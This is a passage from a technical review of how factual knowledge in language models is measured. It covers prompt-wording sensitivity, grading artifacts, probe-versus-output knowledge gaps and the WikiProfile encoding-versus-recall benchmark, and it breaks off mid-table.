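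| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 9 → 10 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 5 → 5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 21 → 16 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 17 → 5 |

Faghih and colleagues interpret the gains as partial recovery of knowledge the models already had. But all six models that gained right answers also attempted more questions, even though the prompt told them to say when they did not know. Accuracy among attempted questions fell in four of the six. GPT-4.1 gives the strongest evidence of real recovery, since its right answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no new wrong ones. A fair comparison would also include a prompt that encourages the model to answer without giving it paraphrases.

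A refusal is weaker evidence of a missing fact than a wrong answer is, because the model may have the fact and decline to state it. Evaluators can repeat refused questions with an instruction to give a best guess, report those answers separately, and correct for guessing. Refusals also need their own label in any measure of stability. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) records the variation between samples as undefined, not zero, when a model gives fewer than two usable answers, because a model that always refused would otherwise appear perfectly stable.

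### How much of the instability comes from grading?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from rigid grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each and greedy decoding. They compared conventional scoring with grades from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Conventional scoring used likelihoods for the multiple-choice benchmarks and fixed rules for extracting and matching answers on two of the open-ended ones.

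On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The methods differ in what they score as well as in strictness, since likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the options while the judge grades the model's written answer. Still, likelihood scores that vary by 65 points across templates are clearly a poor measure of what the model knows.

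Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order was the same for every template.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, however, the conventional grader uses software that recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. The problem is therefore that some graders miss correct answers, whether or not they are language models. Even with better grading, considerable disagreement remained on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

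Individual answers can change between templates even when average scores are stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Even with human grading, correctness was the same under every template for only 73% of questions across all six benchmarks. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA. Some of the changes on GPQA may come from guessing among four options.

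The SimpleQA result is weak evidence about the effect of rewording, because the templates only added an instruction in front of each question, such as "Channel your inner detective". Even so, GPT-4.1-mini's correctness changed on six of the 50 questions (12%). When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, the same model was right on some wordings but not all for 14% of questions. The sample of 50 is too small for a close comparison, but the similar rates raise the possibility that almost any change to the prompt causes much of this instability, whether or not it rewords the question.

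A judge's mistakes also accumulate over wordings, as lucky guesses do. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, it will accept at least one of ten answers for 9.6% of unknown facts. If it wrongly rejects 2% of right answers, it will reject at least one of ten for 18% of the facts that the model answered correctly every time, and all-wordings accuracy will exclude those facts. Mean accuracy changes by at most two points in either case.

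Requiring several judges to agree reduces these errors but can remove questions from the test. Faghih and colleagues accepted a label only if at least three of four judges, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5, chose it. Their results for Qwen-3 1.7B with reasoning cover only 226 of the 511 TruthfulQA questions, apparently because the judges disagreed on the rest. If unclear answers are more common on questions where a model is unstable, leaving those questions out makes the model look more consistent than it is.

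## Applying the same scoring to internal probes

The knowledge gap is the difference between the probe's results and the output's, and scoring over many wordings could change both. Gekhman and colleagues measured their 40% average gap with one wording per fact, so part of it may reflect that wording rather than knowledge the model cannot state.

### How K measures knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues score each question by K_q, the share of pairs in which a correct answer ranks above a wrong one. For a fact with n wordings q₁ to qₙ, the full measure is the average:

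K = (K_q₁ + … + K_qₙ) / n.

Assigning scores at random would give a K of about 0.5. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order on every wording, and 0 otherwise.

K can be computed from any method of scoring answers, so internal and stated knowledge can be compared on one scale. The probe supplies the internal score. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores for the output.

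| Output score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Probability | The probability of the whole answer after the question |
| Length-normalised probability | The nth root of that probability for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers lose less |
| P(True) | The model sees the question with a proposed answer and must reply A for correct or B for incorrect; the score is the probability of A relative to B |

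They count a gap as hidden knowledge only if the probe beats the best of the three by a statistically significant margin. In the Volvo B58 example, P(True) ranks five of the eight pairs correctly and plain probability ranks three, so the gap by this rule is 0.375, not 0.625.

### The experiment and its results

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and there is little doubt about what counts as correct. All questions about the same relation used the same template, such as "Who is [X] married to?"

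For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the greedy answer. For 64% of questions, the database's correct answer had not come up, so they added it. A second model judged which answers were correct. They excluded about 8% of questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no wrong answer to compare.

The probe is a linear classifier that reads the hidden state at a single layer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, each paired with the correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at a higher temperature. They used only questions the model could answer because, if they had trained on whatever answers the model produced, most correct ones would have come from familiar questions and most wrong ones from unfamiliar questions. The probe could then have learned to recognise familiar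 questions, which would not help it rank several answers to the same question. They trained a probe on every layer and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions.

The probe beat the best output score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average relative gap was 57% for Gemma, 14% for Llama, and an implied 49% or so for Mistral. If K were 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the output, the relative gap would be 40%.

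P(True) was the best output score in every combination, and it is the reason Llama's gap is so small. Llama can often recognise a correct answer that it is unlikely to produce. Measuring stated knowledge by answer probability alone would give a much larger gap for the same model.

### Correct answers that never came up

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer by hand and scored it with the probe. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. Also requiring the answer's probability to be below 1% reduced this share to 7.2%.

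They also used the scores to choose one answer from the samples.

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2 |
| Highest output probability | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, with the correct answer added | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice from the list with the correct answer left as sampled | 44.3 |

When choosing only among sampled answers, the probe beat output probability by 1.4 points. The larger gain, from 23.7% to 32.0%, required someone to supply answers that the model did not produce. The probe is therefore much better than output probability at ranking whole lists of answers, but only slightly better at choosing one from those the model produces.

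The probe's training may have helped it with the answers added by hand. Its correct training examples all matched the database's answer exactly, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples, which can be oddly formed. The added answers are also in the database's form, so a probe that had learned to prefer standard names would favour them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because many wrong candidates, such as "BMW", are standard names too.

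A classifier that sees only the text of the answers would test for this. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran such a check on models that wrote conclusions from logical premises. For a model with four billion parameters, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, including its length and format, reached an AUC of 0.947, while the probe reached 0.818. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right item scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot from the text, so the text should be less useful for predicting correctness when the answers are names of people and companies.

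### A thousand samples of one wording

Using only the original question saved computation, but the 1,000 samples do not make up for the missing paraphrases, because they all come from the probability distribution for one wording. If none of the 1,000 samples contains a correct answer, the chance of producing one is probably below 0.3% for that wording, but this estimate does not apply to other wordings.

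Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.0001 after "Who is [X] married to?" and 0.3 after "[X]'s spouse is". A set of a thousand samples from the question has only a 9.5% chance of including it, while a set of ten samples from the unfinished sentence has a 97% chance. A tester who used only the question would probably conclude that the model cannot state the fact. Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may be facts that the right prompt or context can bring out.

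Tests with equal budgets support the general point, but they didn't use factual questions. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) gave models ten attempts at programming problems. Rewording the problem between attempts raised the share solved at least once by 6.5 to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model. These figures come from the best of three rewording strategies, so they may be slightly high. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), checking proofs with twelve different prompts was more accurate than repeating the best single prompt twelve times. However, the prompts specified different kinds of checks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

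The same issue affects the claim that some correct answers are practically never generated. A direct test would draw 100 answers from each of ten wordings, which takes no more compute than drawing 1,000 from one. If correct answers appeared for most of the 9% of questions, the models could state those facts after all. If they still did not appear, the evidence for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

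### The four scores needed

A tester needs four scores for the same facts to find out how much of the gap comes from using only one wording. The numbers here are invented.

| | One wording | Many wordings, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Output | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Pooling the wordings for both the output and the probe halves the gap between them, from 0.20 to 0.10. The probe also gains from extra wordings because its scores vary with wording too. A tester who pooled only the output would compare 0.64 with the probe's unpooled score of 0.70 and wrongly conclude that the gap had shrunk by 70%, to 0.06. Pooling only the probe would produce the opposite error, widening the gap to 0.24.

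The probe and the model's output therefore need the same wordings, answer forms, rule of combination and candidate answers. Sampling candidates from one wording collects the wrong answers to which the model assigns the highest probability after that wording. The correct answer often has to be added separately because its output probability there is very low. With another wording, the output would tend to score better on the same list, even if the model were no better at answering that wording. Drawing candidates equally from all the wordings avoids this bias.

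This can take less than ten times the compute. An answer's correctness does not depend on how the question was phrased, so the judge has to label each distinct answer only once. The model can also produce the same total number of samples as before. Most of the extra compute goes to scoring each candidate after every wording.

Pooling scores with a plain average can let one wording decide the result, as in the DirectX example. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) reports a related problem in text generation. Averaging next-token probabilities over rewordings produced worse responses, because it sometimes led to tokens that were likely under only some of the wordings. One alternative, which can be applied the same way to the probe and the output, is to rank the candidates on each wording and then average each candidate's rank.

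P(True) needs to be tested with varied instructions as well as varied questions. Gekhman and colleagues always used A for correct and B for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues used letters as labels in a logic task, with B for a conclusion that follows and A for one that does not, the scores of larger models sometimes reversed. One four-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. P(True) did not fail like this for Gekhman and colleagues, since it was their best output score, but it might have done better with the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of letters.

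### Averaging K and pooling scores

Following the definition of K exactly would probably change the gap between the probe and the output very little. Because K ranks the candidates for each wording before averaging, the gap over several wordings is the average of the separate gaps, and it changes systematically only if the original wording was unusual. The small changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues found suggest that original wordings are usually typical, at least for the output. The gap could still change if the probe works best on the wording it was trained on. K*, like all-wordings accuracy, cannot rise as wordings are added, for either the probe or the output.

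Pooling the scores before ranking can change the gap, because errors that vary with the wording can cancel out. A simple model shows when this narrows it. For a pair of answers, let d be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one, and suppose that

d = m + e.

Here m is the model's stable preference for the correct answer, and e is the effect of the wording, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. One wording ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over n independent wordings divides the standard deviation of e by √n, so the probability becomes Φ(√n × m/s).

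The table applies this to four wordings. In the top row, m/s is 0.5 for the output and 1.5 for the probe. In the bottom row, it is 0.1 for the output and 0.5 for the probe.

| Case | Output, one → four wordings | Probe, one → four wordings | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe close to its ceiling | 69% → 84% | 93% → 99.9% | 24 → 16 |
| Output preference very weak | 54% → 58% | 69% → 84% | 15 → 26 |

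Pooling narrows the gap in the top row because the probe has little room to improve. It widens the gap in the bottom row because the probe has a stable preference for pooling to reveal, while the output has almost none. Pooling also lowers accuracy when errors are consistent. If m/s is −0.5, the chance of ranking the pair correctly falls from 31% with one wording to 16% with four.

So there is no mathematical reason to expect pooling to shrink the gap between the probe and the output in every model. The gap shrinks if unstable wording effects cause most of the output's errors but not most of the probe's. A gap that remained after pooling would mean that the output consistently favours wrong answers, or barely favours any answer, on facts where the hidden states favour the right one.

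### Probes trained on a single wording

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 labelled questions that used the same four templates as the test, whereas the output scores involved no such training. The probe's performance on other wordings is unknown.

A probe that depends on its training template would distort the comparison with the model's output. Suppose the probe scores 0.70 on that template and 0.60 on each of nine others, while the output scores 0.50 on all ten. The probe's average is 0.61, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Nearly half of the hidden knowledge would seem to be an effect of wording, when in fact the probe had failed to transfer and the hidden states might hold the same information on all ten wordings.

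Studies disagree about how well probes transfer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction in hidden states that separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original TruthfulQA questions. On reworded questions, its AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, barely above chance, in all five models. The models had been fine-tuned to give incorrect answers, so the direction may reflect that training more than factual knowledge.

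*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found much better transfer. A probe trained on original TruthfulQA answers reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions it had not seen, a drop of 7.2%. But the rewording came from fixed templates and changed only the answers. Neither study tested an ordinary factual probe on natural paraphrases of the question, the case that matters here.

The choice of layer may be part of the problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. When the statements contained "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 misclassified almost all of them, and only probes from the middle layers handled both forms well. A tester who picks a layer using a single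 template could therefore choose one where the probe has learned the form of the sentence. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge correctness changed the direction the probe learned and could improve its transfer between factual tasks.

A probe may also pick up the answer that the model is about to give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second was more accurate, often above 90%, so hidden states contain a strong signal about the coming answer. That signal must change when rewording changes the answer, and part of the probe's score could then rise and fall with the output's score.

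The remedy is to train the probe on several wordings and test it on new facts in wordings it has never seen. Comparing that result with its score on familiar wordings would show how much the probe depends on phrasing. A low score on new wordings would not prove that the information is missing, but training a new probe on those wordings would show whether a linear classifier can find it.

### What existing studies can say

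No study published by early December 2026 appears to report all four scores for factual questions. Several have measured parts of the comparison.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether wording affects probes as much as outputs. They scored probes and P(True) on the same true and false statements after adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. They trained new probes for each version, so poor transfer between versions cannot explain the results. On simple factual statements, all methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and did worse as the text became more unusual. P(True) fell faster than the linear probe, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43, so the gap between them widened.

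The pattern did not hold everywhere. On MMLU exam questions, the slopes were −0.59 for P(True) and −0.53 for a non-linear probe. When Haller and colleagues kept only questions the model answered correctly, both slopes were −0.67. In the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, the non-linear probe became much less robust, whereas P(True) became slightly more robust with size. Internal scores are therefore not reliably more stable than output scores. Typos and inverted word order are also harsher changes than ordinary paraphrases. Haller and colleagues did not pool scores across versions of a question.

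Villuri and colleagues compared probes with outputs on logic problems. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered yes to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from its premises, so it was right exactly half the time. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" was usually larger when the conclusion did follow.

| AUC | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
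| Output score | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Gap | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Moving the cutoff between yes and no raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81% without using its hidden states. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This does not explain the 40% gap, because K compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores would not change their order. Gekhman and colleagues had also used output scores, not just the model's written answers, and still found a large gap. The small gaps in the table show that hidden states do not always contain much more information than the output scores, at least when the task is to judge a logical conclusion.

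Their test of different prompts suggests that pooling may help K less than it helps accuracy. Across 18 versions of the prompt, Phi-3.5's accuracy ranged from 87% to 92%, while the AUC of its output score stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. In all five models, rankings varied less than accuracy. If factual questions behave the same way, rewording often changes which answer a model gives without greatly changing how it ranks the candidates. The comparison did not include the probe, and the prompts changed the instructions and labels more than the statement being judged.

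Pooling across rephrasings has been tested only on model outputs. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) asked each question in several wordings and used agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. For two Llama 2 models, this measure separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73. The baseline AUC of 0.5 is not informative, because the baseline appears to give every answer the same confidence. Although pooling gave a better signal of error, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 48% to between 36% and 40%.

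These results allow only a rough estimate of how much pooling would reduce the gap. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, averaging the top three prompts instead of using only the best raised accuracy by 14% in relative terms for BERT-base and 3% for BERT-large. Averaging five lowered it slightly for BERT-large. If K for the output rose by 3 to 14% and the probe did not improve, a gap between 0.70 for the probe and 0.50 for the output would shrink by between 8% and about a third. Any improvement in the probe would make the reduction smaller. But Jiang and colleagues started from the best prompt they could find, and pooling might add more to an ordinary one.

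By this estimate, pooling would leave most of the gap in Gemma and Mistral. It could remove nearly all of Llama's 14% gap, since a 14% rise in the output score would close it. But the estimate uses accuracy from 2018 models to predict K in 2024 models, so although it supports running the experiment, it can't replace the result.

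## Testing whether an unanswered fact was ever stored

Training a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely give for their strongest models. When a model still fails to give a fact under some or all wordings, a tester can look for the fact with tasks that need only the model's answers. One example is the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

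| Task | In the example | What success suggests | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the original text | Continue a Wikipedia passage that stops just before Paterson's name | The model holds the fact | The passage made the name easy to guess |
| Recognise the answer | Pick the bassist from four names | The model links Paterson with the band | It ruled out the other names |
| Answer the reverse question | Name the band, given Paterson | The link works in both directions | Other clues in the question pointed to the band |
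| Reason first | Write out related facts, then answer | The fact was hard to reach | The model inferred or guessed the answer |

A model that fails all four tasks probably lacks the fact, but success is harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate missing facts from unreachable ones, and it applies all four tasks to the same facts.

### How WikiProfile classifies a fact

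WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and a web search check rejected questions with more than one answer. The researchers then inspected the 237 facts for which four frontier models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. Among 50 other facts that three of the four models had missed, they found three errors. Faulty questions therefore explain only a few of the failures.

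Two of the ten tasks measure whether a fact is *encoded*, meaning that the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it was trained on. In one task the model completes the passage, and in the other it reads the passage and then answers a question about the missing detail. Four more tasks measure whether the model *knows* the fact by having it answer a question without the passage. The answer is the object (the bassist) in two of these tasks and the subject (the band) in the other two. Each pair has one question in the article's words and one in conversational English. The last four tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

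Each model answered every question eight times at a temperature of 1. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct answers do not count, so three right answers, one wrong answer and four refusals give a grade of 0.75. A question passes if its grade is above 0.5. A fact is encoded if at least one of the two encoding tasks passes, and known if all four questions pass.

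Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding with reasoning switched off, so the model could not derive the answer step by step. They measured knowledge both with and without reasoning, which gives five profiles.

### Results for 13 models

The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Encoded, known directly | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with reasoning | Not encoded, not known |
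|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

A *recall failure* is a fact that the model has encoded but does not reliably give when asked. When the model answers without reasoning, the second and third columns of figures both count as recall failures. Calderon and colleagues use the term only for the third column, the facts that the model fails to recall even with reasoning.

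GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 encoded but failed to recall 33.7% of all facts, and Gemini 3 Pro 25.8%. The paper reports this range as 25 to 33% in its introduction and 26 to 34% in its results section, apparently only because of rounding.

Reasoning recovered 64% of these facts for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. The published range for the seven models designed to reason is 40 to 65%, which matches the profile percentages. For facts that were not encoded, the paper gives a recovery rate of 5 to 15% in one place and 5 to 20% in another. The profiles imply roughly 4 to 19%, so the wider range fits better. These rates are based on very few facts, about six out of 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

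Model size mainly affected encoding. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts neither encoded nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not known rose from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, now limits the best models. That conclusion applies to facts like those in WikiProfile, which they chose partly because models had probably seen them in training, so it does not mean that these models have stored 95% of all facts.

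Results for newer models are scarce. Calderon and colleagues' August 2026 summary of the work still covered the same 13 models, and no later WikiProfile results appear to have been published. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on a harder task, recalling every documented account of a matter where sources differ. Extra reasoning substantially improved complete recall for some frontier models but did not help consistently.

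### How much of the gap comes from the counting rule?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. This difference alone can produce a large gap between the shares of facts counted as encoded and as known. If a model succeeds on each task or question independently 90% of the time, 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts count as encoded and 0.9⁴, or 66%, count as known, even though the passage doesn't help the model.

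| Case | Encoded (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks independent, each passing 90% of the time | 99.0 | 65.6 | 33.4 |
| 80% of facts always pass; the rest pass each task half of the time | 95.0 | 81.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5, measured | 95.3 | 61.8 | 33.5 |

Assuming independence overstates the effect because a model tends to pass or fail tasks about the same fact together. A model that has seen a fact thousands of times will probably pass all six tasks, and one that has never seen it will probably fail them all. In the middle row of the table, the average pass rate is the same 90%, but the failures are concentrated in a fifth of the facts, so the counting rule produces a gap of only 14 points.

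GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, and both reverse questions for 74%. It passed all four for about 65%, compared with the 61% expected if failures in the two directions were independent and 74% if they overlapped as much as possible. The failures therefore overlap only a little, so requiring success in both directions lowers the score considerably.

A reverse question also has a different correct answer, so it is not a paraphrase of the direct question. If only direct questions counted, the share of all facts counted as known would rise from 62% to about 79% for GPT-5 and from 72% to about 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gaps of 16 and 13 points would remain between encoding and knowledge. The counting rule could explain even these gaps, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of two independent tasks has a 99% chance of passing at least one and an 81%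 chance of passing both.

The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that models store facts they cannot recall. A better test would compare a model's answers to the direct question when it is asked after the passage and when it is asked on its own. These two conditions differ mainly in whether the model sees the passage, and neither gives it an extra chance to pass.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

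Calderon and colleagues also base their conclusion on rare facts, which they identify by how few people view the Wikipedia page. The table compares the most and least viewed fifths for Gemini 3 Pro with two invented cases in which all tasks are independent. (The paper's text gives figures for Gemini 3 Pro that its charts assign to Gemini 3 Flash; those below come from the charts.)

| Facts | Encoded (%) | Recalled without reasoning, if encoded (%) |
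|---|---|---|
| Most viewed fifth | 99.3 | 82.5 |
| Least viewed fifth | 95.8 | 61.2 |
| Invented: 95% pass rate per task | 99.8 | 81.5 |
| Invented: 85% pass rate per task | 97.8 | 52.2 |

The measured gap is 3.5 points for encoding and 21 for recall, which Calderon and colleagues interpret as a sign that rare facts are stored but hard to reach. In the invented cases, a ten-point difference on every task produces a two-point gap in encoding and a 29-point gap in recall. The counting rule would therefore produce a similar pattern if rare facts were slightly harder on every task, with or without the passage. The high encoding rate shows that Gemini 3 Pro can reproduce most of these rare facts when it sees the original text.

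Reverse questions give stronger evidence because both sides of the comparison use the same counting rule. The table shows the percentage of encoded facts for which a model passed both phrasings without reasoning.

| Model | Direct, open answer | Reverse, open answer | Direct, multiple choice | Reverse, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 85.1 | 92.0 |
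| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 81.2 | 97.4 | 95.1 |

GPT-5 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when it had to produce the answer, but better when it only had to recognise it. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and harder by 0.3 to 6.5 points for the other four. A model that lacked the link between the band and the bassist would have trouble in either format, so this pattern suggests a problem with recall.

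The wrong options may explain part of the difference. The reverse question about Paterson says that he formed a band with three former members of Friends Again, yet Friends Again is one of the four options. A model can eliminate that option without knowing anything about Paterson. The comparison would be more reliable if the wrong options in both directions were equally hard to reject.

The fact that reasoning recovers some facts also supports the view that the problem is recall, since a fact has to pass all four questions both before and after reasoning. Calderon and colleagues stress that reasoning helps most where recall is weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. But more of the rare facts had failed without reasoning, so there were more to recover. Reasoning recovered 52% of the rare facts that had failed and 65% of the popular ones.

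The lower recovery rate for facts that were not encoded is harder to interpret, because the model probably got several of the four questions about each of these facts wrong. For an encoded fact, it may have missed only one, so reasoning would need to correct only that answer.

### Does the original passage make guessing easier?

The passage contains clues that the separate question leaves out. For instance, a Wikipedia passage about Oasis mentions that the band formed in Manchester before it names the venue of their first gig, so a model that never learned the answer could guess a well-known small venue there. The question "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" doesn't mention the city.

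Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. Their instructions for choosing facts reject "South Africa" as the completion of a sentence that has just mentioned Johannesburg. But they rate "tennis player" as an excellent completion after "a British professional", where a model has a fair chance of guessing the sport. They also require the passage to point strongly to one kind of answer, which narrows the range of guesses.

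Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14% of the facts, and it must have learned some of those. So 14% is a rough upper limit on the share of answers that are obvious from the text. Larger models probably guess better, so some of GPT-5's 95% may still come from guessing.

Encoding in the best models stayed close to its maximum even when a task passed only if more than 99% of the graded answers were right, which with eight samples means all of them. This stricter cutoff rules out lucky guesses that vary between samples, but not those the model repeats every time.

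Facts from after a model's training would provide a direct control. WikiProfile includes a question about a museum that received a fossil on loan in December 2024. A model whose training data ended before then can only guess the museum. A tester could measure how often the model correctly completes many passages about such facts. Invented subjects could serve the same purpose, as they do for ordinary questions.

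### Why reasoning helps a model recall a fact

A question about one simple fact has no steps to work through, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can run with reasoning on or off. They used 1,000 questions from a corrected version of SimpleQA and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from templates.

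They drew 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. The relative gain was no larger for questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps. Few questions had such labels, but the result suggests the benefit doesn't come mainly from breaking questions into parts.

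Gekhman and colleagues then tested two explanations on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers. To test this, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra length contributed to the gain. On SimpleQA, the benefit grew with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

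The other explanation is that the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. To test it, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning and removed any that gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and gave the model the remaining facts with the question. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had wrongly answered Jitari Malla. Given the facts about the other kings, it correctly answered Birendra. Across both sets of questions, these lists of facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

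Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to the related facts, based on results for many samples per question. For a single answer, extra computation seems to matter more. They report that ordinary reasoning gives 27.9% accuracy on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If these figures are comparable with those above, the repeated sentence accounts for about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions.

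Writing down facts can also make answers less accurate when some of those facts are false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

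An answer that appears only after reasoning is not always a stored fact. In one of the paper's examples, the model said an inventor entered the US hall of fame in 2019, then corrected this to 2018 after the repeated sentence. The correction could easily have been just a different guess. Lucky guesses also raise pass@k when k is large, and any-wording accuracy when there are many wordings. WikiProfile's requirement is much stricter, because most of the model's answers to each of the four questions must be right after reasoning.

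A model that fails to recall a fact after reasoning may still have stored it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step, and found that models do not use their best reasoning for recall by default. They also showed that further training with rewards for right answers can improve recall. A tester can therefore try telling the model to think step by step before concluding that reasoning does not help.

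### Why 104 tests found no effect of phrasing

Calderon and colleagues report that phrasing did not affect their results. They compared questions in the article's words with conversational versions, using both direct and reverse questions in open and multiple-choice form. Testing 13 models with and without reasoning gave 104 comparisons, and none showed a statistically significant difference after correcting for multiple tests.

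The tests compared how many facts passed with each phrasing, not whether the same facts passed. Suppose a model is tested on 2,000 facts.

| | Conversational version passes | Conversational version fails |
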